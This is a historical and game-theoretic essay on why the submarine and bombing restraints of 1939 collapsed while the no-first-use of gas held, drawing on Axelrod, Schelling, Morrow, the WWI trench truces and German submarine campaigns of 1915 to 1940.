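# Why some wartime restraints collapse under rival pressure and others hold

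## The wartime rules of 1939 and the question they raise

Between the two world wars, governments tried to limit submarine attacks on merchant ships, the aerial bombing of civilians, and the use of poison gas. By mid-September 1939, two weeks into the Second World War, Britain, France and Germany had each accepted some version of all three limits. Such limits on how, where or with what a state fights are called restraints when the state keeps them even though breaking them might bring a military gain.

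The submarine limit lasted about six weeks. The bombing limit collapsed in Poland within two weeks and between Britain and Germany during 1940. The major powers, by contrast, stockpiled gas and prepared for gas warfare but did not use gas against one another on the battlefield.

### Submarines and merchant ships

Naval custom set rules for how warships should treat merchant ships long before submarines existed. Under these prize rules, a warship must order a merchant ship to stop and then search it. It may fire only if the ship keeps refusing to stop or resists the search, and it may not sink the ship until the crew and passengers are safe. A surface cruiser could follow these rules with little danger, but a submarine has no room for prisoners and survives by staying hidden. A captain who surfaces to search a freighter exposes his submarine to aircraft and any armed ship nearby. In the First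 World War, Germany abandoned the rules in large zones around the British Isles and adopted unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships without warning and without providing for their crews.

Britain wanted to abolish the submarine. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–1922, the French, Italian, Japanese and American delegations joined the British in deploring what Germany had done but voted to keep their submarines, according to Mallison and Mallison's *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*. The five powers then signed a treaty that applied the prize rules to submarines "under any circumstances". A submarine that could not follow the rules had to let the ship go, and anyone who broke them could be tried as if for piracy, even if a superior had ordered the act. The signatories also recognized "the practical impossibility" of using submarines against commerce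 without breaking the rules, so they banned that use among themselves (U.S. Department of State, *Unperfected Treaty No. R–6*, 1922). France did not ratify the treaty, and it never came into force.

Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 dropped the ban and the piracy clause but kept the less ambitious prize rules. It also specified that a lifeboat counts as a place of safety only if land or another ship is close enough, in the current sea and weather, to make it one. In November 1936, shortly before the rest of the treaty lapsed at the end of the year, the signatories restated Article 22 in a separate document, the London Protocol, and invited other states to join. Germany joined within three weeks and the Soviet Union the following February. The UK Government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* lists more than forty states that had signed or joined before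 the war.

On paper, then, this was the strongest of the three limits, because the Protocol had no clause releasing a state whose enemy broke the rules. According to Hansard (1935), the official record of the British Parliament, the First Lord of the Admiralty reported that German negotiators had even volunteered to accept the rules "irrespective of whether they are adhered to by all other Powers".

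The Protocol's weakness was that it did not define a merchant ship. At the Washington conference, the Italian delegate, Carlo Schanzer, had asked for a clear definition. Elihu Root, a former American secretary of state, replied that no term in international law was better understood and that defining it would only confuse matters. The conference supplied no definition, and Mallison and Mallison note that the ambiguity remained. A freighter that sails in a naval convoy, or has orders to attack any submarine it meets, is registered as a merchant ship but functions more like a warship, and the Protocol contained no guidance for a submarine captain on which description counted.

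### Bombing from the air

No treaty dealt specifically with air attack on cities. The Hague regulations of 1907 forbade the bombardment of undefended towns "by whatever means", but they left open what an air force might do to a defended town or a factory inside one. The Washington conference referred the question to a commission of jurists, who met at The Hague over the winter of 1922–1923 and drafted a code.

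The draft, reproduced in *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 1923), was strict. Article 22 forbade bombing to terrorize civilians, destroy non-military private property, or injure non-combatants. Article 24 allowed attacks only on listed military objectives: forces, military works and depots, important and well-known arms factories, and transport lines in military use. Away from the front, an aircraft had to abstain if it could not hit such a target without bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the fighting on land, the rules were looser and permitted bombing a town if the troops gathered there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. No government ever adopted the draft in binding form.

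The rules in September 1939 were therefore a set of promises, most of them newly made. On 1 September, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the governments of Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland each to declare that it would "in no event, and under no circumstances" bomb civilian populations or unfortified cities, "upon the understanding" that all its opponents did likewise (U.S. Department of State, 1939). The replies kept the condition. Britain promised to bomb only strictly military objectives, on the same understanding (British Embassy, 1939). In the French reply, which Bullitt (1939), the American ambassador in Paris, cabled home that evening, France reserved the right to take any appropriate action if the enemy did not observe the same limits. Adolf Hitler wrote that he "unconditionally" endorsed the request for public declarations, and two sentences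 later called it a "self-evident prerequisite" that opposing air forces keep to the same rule (Hansard, *War and Civilians German Declarations*, 1939).

Nobody had been appointed to judge whether the condition was met. On 13 September the German high command announced that it would break resistance in Polish towns with all the means at its disposal. According to a telegram published by the U.S. Department of State (1939), it argued that Poland had called on the people of Warsaw to fight as irregulars and had itself turned open towns into war zones. Germany thus presented the end of its restraint as the consequence of a Polish breach.

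The pledges were vague as well as conditional. British bombing instructions, in a British Embassy (1939) paper of 12 September, classed soldiers billeted in a town, or a troopship at a commercial wharf, as unquestionably military objectives. They included a warning that bombing such a target might endanger civilians out of all proportion to its importance, and left the decision to the commander on the spot. Two commanders could apply these instructions honestly and reach opposite decisions. The pledges lacked a clear threshold, a line simple enough that both sides can see when someone has crossed it.

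### Poison gas

The gas rule had such a line, since any use of gas in war was a breach. Few of the officials who first discussed the rule thought it would work. In 1920 the military advisers of the League of Nations, the international organization founded after the First World War, said that gas was cruel, but no crueller than some other methods if used only against combatants. They also thought that limiting production in peacetime would not stop its use in war. The French delegate René Viviani argued that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be harder to control than the manufacture of guns. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders 2025) traces these debates and describes how public opinion kept the subject under discussion despite the officials' reluctance.

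The Washington treaty of 1922 contained an article against gas, which failed along with the submarine articles that France disliked. Three years later, at a Geneva conference on the arms trade, the United States proposed a ban on exporting gas for use in war. France instead suggested a protocol against using it, and Poland had bacteriological weapons added. The resulting Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 is barely a page long. It reused the 1922 language almost word for word and came into force in February 1928.

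The Protocol works as a contract. Its parties "agree to be bound as between themselves", and Zanders draws two consequences from the phrase. A state has no obligation under the Protocol to an enemy that has not joined it, and once one belligerent uses gas, the other is free to retaliate in kind, that is, with gas. Britain, France and the Soviet Union stated this in reservations when they joined, declaring that the Protocol would cease to bind them if an enemy, or an enemy's ally, broke it. Because the Protocol did not restrict development, production or stockpiling, a state could keep the weapons it would need to retaliate. NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, concludes that the contractual character and the reservations together made the Protocol a no-first-use agreement, a promise not to use a weapon unless the enemy uses it first.

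Germany had joined the Geneva Protocol in 1929 without reservation. When asked in September 1939 whether it would observe the Protocol, it replied through the Swiss that it would for the duration of the war, but reserved "full liberty of action" if the enemy did not. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Geneva Protocol*, the United States and Japan were the only great powers that were not parties. The U.S. Senate had never voted on the Protocol, but in June 1943 Roosevelt declared that the United States would under no circumstances use the weapons it covered unless its enemies used them first.

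### One condition for three limits

Britain and France put all three limits into a single declaration on 3 September 1939. They would bombard only "strictly military objectives in the narrowest sense of the word", follow the submarine rules of 1936 and abide by the Geneva Protocol. If the enemy failed to observe any of these restrictions, they reserved the right to take whatever action they considered appropriate. This is reciprocity, which means keeping a restraint on condition that the enemy keeps it, and answering a breach with a breach. The clause also allowed more than retaliation in kind. Read literally, it could have let Britain respond to a German breach of the submarine rules by lifting its own limits on bombing.

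Ten days later the House of Lords argued about that clause, in a debate printed in Hansard (1939). Lord Mottistone wanted the government to say that it would never break its word, even for certain victory. He feared that a country would bomb a small town for the sake of its little factory, then a larger town, then a city, until both sides had destroyed each other's capitals for no military result. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, would not make that promise, and repeated that British restraint depended on German restraint. Lord Strabolgi, for the Labour Party, said that an unconditional promise would let Germany stop using men and material to protect its cities from air raids, which would be "a tremendous advantage".

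Strabolgi was describing competitive pressure, the incentive to drop a restraint because a rival has dropped it, may drop it, or gains while one's own side keeps it. He was wrong about which restraints would collapse under that pressure. He said reprisals against merchant shipping were unthinkable for Britain under any circumstances, but *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) dates British unrestricted attacks on German shipping to the following spring.

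| Limit | When it broke | Who broke it first | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines must follow prize rules (London Protocol, 1936) | 17 October 1939, when Germany ordered attacks on all enemy merchant ships without warning | Germany; Britain followed in spring 1940, and the United States, against Japan, on 7 December 1941 | An earlier, isolated breach: a German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia* on 3 September 1939, against orders |
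| Aircraft may bomb only military objectives (pledges of September 1939) | September 1939 in Poland; during 1940 between Britain and Germany | Germany in Poland; disputed between Britain and Germany | In the first weeks British aircraft over Germany dropped leaflets |
| No first use of gas (Geneva Protocol, 1925) | Held on the battlefield between the major powers | None of them, against another | Italy, a party, used gas in Ethiopia before the war; Japan, not a party, used it in China |

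The legal wording explains little of this pattern. The submarine Protocol had the most formal text and no escape clause, and it lasted about six weeks. The bombing and gas pledges carried almost the same escape clause, but only the gas pledges held. The explanation must lie mostly in the weapons, in what each side feared from the other, or in the armed services that would have had to use them.

### From 1939 to rules about who approves force

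This history now interests people concerned with force-approval rules, which are rules within a state or army that set whose consent a commander needs before using force. Such a rule might require two or three people to agree before an automated weapon fires. Because each approval takes time, a rival who requires only one, or none, may shoot first, so the side with the slower rule faces a new form of Strabolgi's worry. The limits of 1939 offer well-documented cases of states deciding, during a war, whether to keep a rule that might be helping the enemy. Legro studied them in 1994 for a similar reason, when the concern was the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a torpedoed liner or a gassed trench is hard to hide from the enemy, but the enemy cannot easily see how many officers approved a strike.

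Several kinds of evidence bear on this question. Theorists have worked out when enemies can keep a bargain that no court enforces. The archives record what ministers, admirals and air marshals said to one another as each limit held or failed, and the wars in Korea and Vietnam supply further cases of limited fighting. Statistical studies cover compliance with the laws of war across many more conflicts, and survey experiments test whether the public cares about compliance. Further evidence comes from which restraints governments revived after wars and how armies now handle approval for nuclear and automated weapons.

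The central comparison uses three cases from one war. Legro counts the single war as an advantage, and in one respect he is right, because differences in what was at stake cannot explain why the same conflict produced three different outcomes. But submarines, bombers and gas also differed in many other ways, including how useful commanders thought them, how easily an enemy could retaliate, and how obvious a breach was. With three outcomes and at least that many possible causes, several explanations will fit equally well.

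The cases were also not independent of one another. In September 1942 Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, forbade his crews to rescue survivors of the ships they sank. He told them to be harsh, citing the Allied bombing of German cities.

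## What theory predicts about restraint between enemies

No authority could punish the warring states of 1939 for breaking a limit while the war went on, so each limit could last only as long as both sides preferred keeping it to breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains fairly precisely when two enemies will have that preference. How they settle on a particular limit is a separate problem.

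### The repeated game

The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, which Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) applied to rivals who meet repeatedly. Two sides each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep a rule or break it. If both keep it, each receives R, the reward for mutual restraint. If both break it, each receives P. If only one breaks it, that side receives T, the temptation, and the other receives S. Each side ranks these outcomes T > R > P > S. A government would most like to bomb an enemy that does not bomb back, and would least like to hold back its own bombers while the enemy bombs.

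If the two sides meet only once, both break the rule. T is better than R and P is better than S, so each side does better by breaking it whatever the enemy does. Both end up with P, although both would have preferred R. Repetition can change this, because a side that breaks the rule today may be worse off tomorrow as a result. Axelrod uses a number w between 0 and 1 for the weight of the next period relative to the present one. This weight is lower when leaders are impatient or when the war may end before the next period.

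Suppose that each side follows a policy of permanent retaliation: it keeps the rule until the enemy breaks it, and from then on breaks it in every period. A side that keeps the rule receives R + wR + w²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − w). A side that breaks it receives T once and P ever after, or T + wP/(1 − w). Keeping the rule is at least as good when

R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w), which rearranges to w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

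In the fraction, T − R is the immediate gain from a breach, and T − P is that gain plus R − P, the loss in each later period. With Axelrod's illustrative payoffs, T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the gain and the loss are both 2, so the threshold is 0.5. At a weight of 0.9, keeping the rule is worth 30 points and breaking it 14. At 0.4, keeping it is worth 5 and breaking it about 5.7, so the rule fails.

If the forbidden weapon is more decisive, so that T rises to 9, the immediate gain becomes 6 and the threshold rises to 0.75. A government with a weight of 0.6, which would have kept the earlier rule, will break this one. If the weapon could end the war outright, restraint is even less likely to hold than the formula suggests, because a defeated enemy cannot retaliate.

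| Situation | T | R | P | Smallest w at which restraint can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's illustration | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The weapon is more decisive | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Retaliation hardly hurts | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| Mutual use would be ruinous | 5 | 3 | −5 | 0.20 |

Fear of mutual use lowers the threshold for restraint, and it can outweigh a large temptation. With a temptation payoff (T) of 9 and a mutual-use payoff (P) of −5, the threshold is only about 0.43.

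Permanent retaliation is the harshest answer available. Axelrod was more interested in tit for tat, which keeps the rule at first and then copies whatever the enemy did in the last period. It deters less because it stops retaliating once the enemy returns to the rule. An enemy can break the rule every other period and accept S in the periods between to restore peace. With S at 0 and the original payoffs, tit for tat needs a weight of at least 2/3 instead of 0.5. With T at 9, it cannot hold at any weight unless S is below −3, because otherwise both sides would do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by showing restraint.

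### Endings, unequal risks and accidents

If both sides know which period will be the last, neither has any reason to keep the rule in it. Each can foresee this, so neither has a reason to keep it in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The sides in a war seldom know when it will end, but one side's collapse can have a similar effect by lowering w. Axelrod's example is Julius Caesar's account of how Pompey's allies deserted him once his prospects looked hopeless. By this reasoning, restraint should weaken as a war nears its end. But *Order within anarchy*, a 2014 book by the political scientist James Morrow, finds that violations tend to come early in wars. The game can explain part of this, because a state whose weight on the future is below its threshold has no reason to wait before breaking the rule.

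Each side also has its own payoffs and therefore its own threshold, and restraint requires both sides to be above theirs. A country whose cities lie out of range loses little from mutual bombing, so its P is close to R and its threshold is high, as in the third row of the table. If its P is higher than R, it gains from lifting the rule even when the enemy lifts it too, and no weight on the future will keep it restrained. The legal scholar Eric Posner argues in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, his review of Morrow's book, that a state may break a rule that disadvantages it, but may also break one that disadvantages its enemy, because it cannot expect the enemy to comply.

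The simple game also assumes that each side sees at once what the other did. If a breach stays hidden for two periods, the side that committed it collects T twice, and the threshold in Axelrod's illustration rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Delayed detection is a particular problem for force-approval rules.

Mistakes can also end restraint. Under permanent retaliation, a single misread event ends it for good. If each side has a 1 percent chance per period of misreading the other's move, the chance that both get through fifty periods without an error is about 37 percent. Tit for tat survives errors better, but when one side retaliates for a breach that never happened, the other answers the retaliation, and the reprisals pass back and forth. Tit for tat won Axelrod's computer tournament, in which game theorists entered competing programs, and won again when he reran it with a 1 percent rate of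 misperception. These wins are thin support for tit for tat as a policy, because later simulations often favoured more aggressive programs (Northcott and Alexandrova 2015, *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*). Regardless of the tournament results, retaliation has to hurt enough to deter the next breach and still be limited enough for the reprisals to stop.

### Why tacit limits settle on simple lines

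A weight above the threshold makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Mutual breach is also stable, at any weight, because neither side gains by holding back alone. The enemies must also arrive at the same limit, usually from many possible ones and often without being able to talk.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) took up this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He began with puzzles in which people had to coordinate without communicating. When he asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York, a majority chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. The sample was small, and Schelling called it unscientific. Its members lived in New Haven, which may explain why they chose the station. But their answers matched far more often than chance would predict. People looked for whatever was conspicuous and unique, and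 expected others to do the same.

Schelling found much the same pattern when interests conflicted. In another puzzle, two commanders each want as much territory as possible without a clash, and each must choose a line to send troops to without consulting the other. If the map shows a river, it is the obvious place to stop, and the commander who gets less land will accept it because he knows the other expects him to.

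Schelling concluded from this that tacit limits in war have to differ from the alternatives in kind, not merely in degree. His main example was poison gas. The belligerents of the Second World War might in principle have settled on gas against soldiers only, gas only for the defending side, or no gas without warning. Some of these rules might have been fairer in their effect on the war. But "no gas" is easier to settle on without talking, because it leaves no question of how much gas is allowed, where, or in what circumstances. Enemies who have to guess at each other's answers to those questions will probably guess differently. Schelling added that states might hesitate to cross such a line even when restraint puts them at a disadvantage, because once they have broken one limit, they may not find another in time to stop the war from widening.

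In a later passage in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he wrote that the Geneva Protocol did not by itself explain why gas went unused, because only the threat of retaliation could enforce the understanding.

The bombing pledges of 1939, which depended on matters of degree, fit Schelling's argument well. The submarine rules fit it less well, since "no sinking without warning" is about as simple as "no gas" and still did not hold. This suggests that a simple line at most helps a restraint hold, though the lack of a definition of a merchant ship may have blurred the line in this case. Schelling claimed only to have shown where to look for the terms of an agreement, and did not estimate how likely enemies are to reach one.

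### Treaties as shared expectations

*The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) argues that the laws of war help mainly by giving enemies who signed a treaty before the war a shared expectation of how each will behave. A pattern of behaviour is stable only if each side's conduct is its best reply to the other's and both sides expect that pattern rather than another possible one. Game theorists call this shared expectation a common conjecture. A treaty puts it in writing publicly, and ratification shows which states accept it. The law can still fail in two ways. A state may reject it openly, which at least warns the others, or accept it and then find that it gains by breaking it.

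Morrow places this account between two schools of thought about international politics. Realists such as John Mearsheimer hold that states follow power and interest, and that institutions cannot change this. Constructivists such as Alexander Wendt hold that shared ideas about proper conduct shape what states want. Morrow argues against the realists that interest alone cannot determine the result when a game has several stable ones. He also objects to the constructivist view because most patterns of conduct are not stable in any given game, so a norm cannot sustain whatever conduct its supporters would like. *Order within Anarchy* (2014) argues that a change in what the players expect of one another can change which action serves their own interest.

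*The Laws of War, Common Conjectures, and Legal Systems in International Politics* (Morrow 2002) identifies three ways a treaty shapes what states expect of each other. It specifies when retaliation is appropriate. It limits retaliation for violations that governments did not control, such as the sinking of the *Athenia*. It also screens out states that are unwilling to comply, because they can decline to ratify. This screening works imperfectly. Germany joined both the submarine rules and the Geneva Protocol, and its signature did not indicate which it would keep.

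Morrow opens his 2009 account with a case in which the two sides disagreed about what counted as a breach. A Japanese law of 1942 classed air raids on Japan as violations of international law, punishable by death. On 19 June 1945 American bombers burned 22 percent of the buildings in Fukuoka. On 15 August, after hearing the emperor's surrender broadcast, officers at the headquarters there beheaded seventeen captured American airmen. One of the officers, Colonel Yoshinao Sato, later testified that the law had been meant to frighten American mothers into starting an anti-war movement. The executions could hardly have worked as deterrence. There were no further raids to deter by then, and the Americans regarded the raids as legitimate warfare and the executions as murder, so they had no reason to see the punishment as a response to their own wrongdoing.

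### The trench truces of the First World War

The most closely studied example of restraint without a treaty comes from the Western Front. The sociologist Tony Ashworth collected diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions and described a practice of "live and let live", in which opposing infantry avoided doing each other much harm. Small-scale fighting took up about 90 percent of soldiers' time in combat, according to Pan Macmillan's summary of his book, *Trench Warfare 1914-18*, and it gave them choices that a large offensive did not. The Christmas truces of 1914 were one episode in this wider pattern, as 1914-1918-online's *Christmas Truce* notes.

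Axelrod used Ashworth's evidence to test his theory. The players were battalions of about a thousand men, facing each other across 100 to 400 yards of ground for weeks at a time. Their daily contact made this a repeated game, whereas two units in a mobile war might meet only once.

Truces often began by coincidence. Both sides brought up food after dark, the front fell quiet, and the ration parties grew careless. Heavy rain stopped the fighting in some places, and the fighting did not always resume when the weather cleared. Soldiers also arranged truces by shouting, but commanders court-martialled some of them and punished whole battalions, so the truces that lasted were mostly unspoken. In the summer of 1915, one British soldier reasoned that British guns could easily destroy the German ration wagons, but that the Germans would then destroy the British ones.

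Each side took care to show that it was holding back by choice. German snipers showed their accuracy by firing at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it. When someone broke the understanding, the other side often retaliated two or three times as heavily. The French in one sector fired two shots for every one they received, but never fired first. Battalions changed places about every eight days, and the departing men explained the local arrangements to their replacements.

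The artillery was a weak point, as the theory of unequal risks would suggest. The gunners sat well behind the line, so they suffered less from retaliation and had less to gain from quiet. Infantrymen gave the artillery's forward observers spare delicacies and asked them not to start trouble. Once, when a salvo landed while British and German troops were standing in the open, a German from a Saxon unit climbed up and shouted an apology, blaming "that damned Prussian artillery". Such an apology distinguishes an accident from a change of policy, as Morrow expects a treaty to do.

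Headquarters wanted the truces stopped but could not tell who was shooting to miss. Some units fired at the same target at the same hour every evening, which looked aggressive to staff officers but let the enemy predict the fire. Another unit kept a coil of German barbed wire and sent a piece to the rear whenever it had to prove it had patrolled no man's land.

Raids ended this restraint. Headquarters ordered parties of ten to two hundred men to enter the enemy trenches and kill or capture whoever they found. Nobody could fake a raid, because a successful one produced prisoners and a failed one produced casualties. Headquarters also decided how heavy the next raid would be, so the battalions could no longer let a quarrel die down. The British command introduced raiding partly to show the French that it was doing its share, and had not planned to end the restraint.

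In the game's terms, the generals had different payoffs from the battalions. The Allied command believed that equal losses favoured the Allies because Germany would run out of men first. Players who prefer mutual killing to mutual quiet will not keep a truce, however much they value the future. The truces lasted as long as the men who wanted them could decide how to fight.

### What the model leaves out

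The trench evidence is less tidy than Axelrod's account of it. Citing Ashworth, he says live and let live occurred in about a third of British trench tours, while Northcott and Alexandrova cite the same pages for about a quarter of the time. By either figure, most of the line had no truce, and the game cannot explain which parts did. Ashworth explained this largely by the difference between elite units, which seldom made truces, and ordinary ones. Breaches were also common, whereas two sides playing tit for tat without errors would never commit any. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about*, similarly objects that snipers and gunners did attack from time to time, and that retaliation stayed under control instead of continuing back and forth.

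Northcott and Alexandrova go further and argue that the model adds nothing to the history, because the soldiers already understood the bargain. One soldier wrote a story in which the British, under orders to raid, offer the Germans money and a stray dog in return for a volunteer prisoner. The Germans refuse, but hand over a fresh corpse on condition that it gets a decent burial. The criticism is fair for the trenches. The model is more useful for comparing cases, where it separates the size of the temptation, the fear of retaliation, and how long the enemies expect to keep facing each other.

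To predict restraint, someone has to supply the payoffs, and this is where the theory is weakest. Axelrod settles the ranking for the trenches in a paragraph, arguing that killing an enemy now improves a unit's chances in a later battle. But if firing mainly gave away a soldier's position, the payoff for firing on a quiet enemy (T) might have been no larger than the payoff for mutual quiet (R), and soldiers would have needed no threat to keep them quiet. The political scientist Joanne Gowa in 1986, and later the statistician Andrew Gelman on the site Good Authority, disputed that the trenches were a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs also changed over time. Axelrod observed that long truces made men care about the soldiers opposite, while raids created a duty to avenge the dead.

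The theory becomes impossible to refute if we infer from a limit's survival that the temptation to break it was small. Independent evidence about the payoffs has to come from the archives. Legro objects that the conditions in the model were much alike for submarines, bombing and gas in the Second World War.

Leaders also act on their estimates of the payoffs, which may be wrong. Take a government with a weight of 0.6 and the true values T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. Keeping the rule is worth 7.5, and breaking it is worth 6.5. If its air staff wrongly persuades the government that bombing will be decisive and that T is 9, it will expect 10.5 from breaking the rule and will give up a restraint that was serving it well.

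## Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1914 to 1945

Germany made a mistake of this kind in 1917. Its naval staff calculated that submarines could defeat Britain within five months if they stopped following the prize rules. The submarines sank about as much shipping as the staff had forecast, but Britain kept fighting and the United States joined the war against Germany. In 1939 Germany went to war under similar rules and gave them up within about six weeks, although it had far fewer submarines than in 1917.

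One explanation is that the rules took away the submarine's main advantage, so any navy at war would sooner or later drop them. A competing explanation is that the German submarine service had trained for attacks on trade and led its government towards them.

### What the rules cost a submarine

A submarine that surfaces to search a freighter loses its concealment, and its captain then has to wait within range of any gun the freighter carries while the freighter's crew take to their boats. A single shell through the hull can leave the submarine unable to dive. As 1914-1918-online notes, the captain also has too few men to put a crew aboard the captured ship and sail it to port.

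Britain made surfacing more dangerous for submarines in both wars. It armed merchant ships, and from 1915 it also used decoys, armed ships disguised as freighters. A decoy's gunners stayed hidden until a submarine came up close, so decoys worked best against captains who surfaced to give a warning. In the second war the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, armed merchant ships under instructions dating from 1938 and told them to report by radio any submarine they sighted. On 1 October 1939 it announced that it had also ordered them to ram submarines if they could. The International Military Tribunal, which tried German leaders at Nuremberg after the war, found that the reporting orders had made merchant ships part of the navy's intelligence network.

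A merchant crew that expects a torpedo without warning has good reason to carry a gun and call for help. But a submarine captain who gives warning has to face the gun and whatever the radio call brings. In the repeated game, these defences lowered R, the value of mutual restraint, for the side with the submarines, so that side had to put more weight on the future for the rule to hold. *Execute Against Japan* (Holwitt 2009) reports that the U.S. Navy's pre-war doctrine barred submarine captains from even trying to search a lone merchant ship, because it might be armed.

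### The First World War campaigns

Germany had about thirty submarines in 1914, compared with Britain's seventy-five. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz had built the German navy around battleships, and his early building programme gave submarines no major role, the historian Paul Halpern writes in a chapter of *Commerce Raiding* (Elleman and Paine 2013). Support for using submarines against trade grew only after the war began, as the British blockade tightened and the Royal Navy hunted down Germany's surface raiders. One naval captain, Magnus von Levetzow, was encouraged by an Arthur Conan Doyle story in which eight enemy submarines starve Britain into surrender in six weeks. He sent it to the Kaiser, according to Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*.

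On 4 February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone, in which it would destroy enemy merchant ships without warning. It warned neutral states that their ships were also at risk. The submarines at first sank about two ships a day. On 7 May one of them torpedoed the liner *Lusitania* off Ireland, killing 1,198 people, 128 of them American. When the United States protested, Germany replied, correctly, that the ship had been carrying war supplies. In August another submarine attacked the liner *Arabic* and killed three Americans. President Woodrow Wilson's government threatened to break off relations, and Germany forbade attacks on passenger liners and moved its main effort to the Mediterranean.

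The navy tried again on 1 March 1916 with fifty-two submarines, citing the guns on British merchant ships as justification. Its captains had orders to spare liners, but on 24 March one of them torpedoed the *Sussex*, a Channel ferry, and injured several Americans. After another American threat, the German government ordered the navy back to the prize rules in late April. Its promise to Washington became known as the Sussex pledge. Admiral Reinhard Scheer, who commanded the main German fleet, was so disgusted that he recalled his submarines.

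Germany backed down both times because of the United States, which was still neutral. Britain could hardly have forced it to by sinking German merchant ships in return, since the blockade had already stopped most German overseas trade and left British submarines few targets. The restraint therefore depended on whether German leaders feared American hostility more than they valued the extra sinkings.

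On 22 December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, argued that Germany no longer needed to limit its submarine attacks on merchant ships. His memorandum drew on the work of grain merchants, bankers and an economics professor. He estimated that Britain had about 10.75 million tons of shipping available. He expected submarines to sink 600,000 tons a month for four months, then 500,000 a month as traffic thinned out. Fear would drive off another 1.2 million tons of neutral shipping, bringing Britain's loss to 39 percent of its available tonnage. Wheat would then run short. Holtzendorff thought the British lacked the discipline for rationing, and that convoys would only gather the targets together. He accepted that the campaign would lead to a break with the United States, but promised that Britain would ask for peace within five months, before American troops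 could make a difference.

The Kaiser, the chancellor and the military chiefs approved unrestricted submarine warfare at Pless on 9 January 1917, and the campaign began on 1 February. Karl Helfferich, the secretary of the treasury, had challenged the navy's statistics three times in the preceding months. Herwig observes that even the opponents argued about tonnage and grain supplies, which let the navy set the terms of the debate.

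| Month in 1917 | Holtzendorff's forecast (tons) | Sunk, German figures | Sunk, British figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 600,000 | 520,412 | 497,095 |
| March | 600,000 | 564,497 | 553,189 |
| April | 600,000 | 860,334 | 867,834 |
| May | 600,000 | 616,316 | 589,603 |
| June | 500,000 | 696,725 | 674,458 |
| July | 500,000 | 555,514 | 545,021 |
| August | 500,000 | 472,372 | 509,142 |

1914-1918-online gives monthly losses from both sides' records, and over the whole period they matched or exceeded the forecast. Germany had only 111 submarines in February 1917. A third were under repair and another third were travelling to or from their stations, so about 32 were on patrol at a time. A 1914 naval study had estimated that a campaign around the British Isles would need at least 222.

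The German forecast was wrong to assume that shipping losses would force Britain to surrender. Four ships could carry Britain's daily grain imports, and the government gave grain priority over other cargoes. It also mixed other grains into wheat flour and made farmers plough up grassland. Merchant ships began sailing in convoys, and submarines sank only 393 of the 95,000 ships that crossed the Atlantic this way. The United States declared war on 6 April 1917, and by the summer of 1918 its soldiers were arriving in France at a rate of 10,000 a day.

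Holtzendorff's expectations were more reasonable in early 1917 than they later seemed. In April, Admiral John Jellicoe, the head of the Royal Navy, told an American visitor that the Germans would win unless Britain could soon stop the shipping losses, and that he saw no way to stop them. Both navies overestimated what the submarines could achieve.

### The German orders of 1939 and 1940

Adolf Hitler began the Second World War with strict orders for German submarines to follow the rules. According to Legro, he hoped to avoid a conflict with Britain and America and to avoid repeating the experience of 1917. Eighteen of Germany's twenty-six ocean-going submarines were already in position around the British Isles when the war began. Dönitz reminded their captains of the orders by radio on 3 September.

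That evening the submarine *U-30* torpedoed the *Athenia* about 250 miles northwest of Ireland, and 112 people died. Its captain, Lemp, said he had taken the liner for an armed cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. Legro writes that the liner had its lights on and was not zigzagging. The evening was clear, and Lemp had come close enough to see that the ship had lifeboats and no guns. Hitler and Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, were convinced no German submarine could have done it. Dönitz, who had trained the captains, thought one of them might have.

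Britain treated the sinking as deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which Legro regards as contrary to the spirit of the London Protocol. German submariners then cited those measures when they asked their superiors for fewer restrictions. The exchange began with a single captain's mistake or disobedience, and tit for tat handles exchanges of that kind badly.

Germany loosened its limits in stages, which the International Military Tribunal later described. Dönitz first allowed attacks on merchant ships that sailed in convoy, refused to stop or used their radios on sighting a submarine. From 21 September 1939 the orders also covered every ship sailing without lights in the English Channel at night, including neutral ships. On 17 October he ordered attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships, reasoning that his captains should expect them to resist. By 18 January 1940 submarines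 could also sink almost any ship without warning in waters near enemy coasts where Germany could blame the loss on a mine.

At first, a ship lost its protection mainly because of something it had done. By mid-October an enemy ship lost it because of what its crew would probably do, and by January a neutral ship could lose it just because of where it was. Each order went only a little further than the one before, and the Protocol did not define a merchant ship in a way that would have set a limit.

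German submarine crews' behaviour changed more slowly than their orders. *The 1942 Laconia Order* (Bennett, 2011) draws on British records of interviews with survivors. On 5 September 1939, the crew of *U-47* pulled a drowned sailor of the freighter *Bosnia* from the sea and tried to revive him. Six days later, the captain of *U-48* gave bread and bandages to men from the *Firby* and promised to radio Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, to ask for help. Churchill confirmed in Parliament that the message had arrived.

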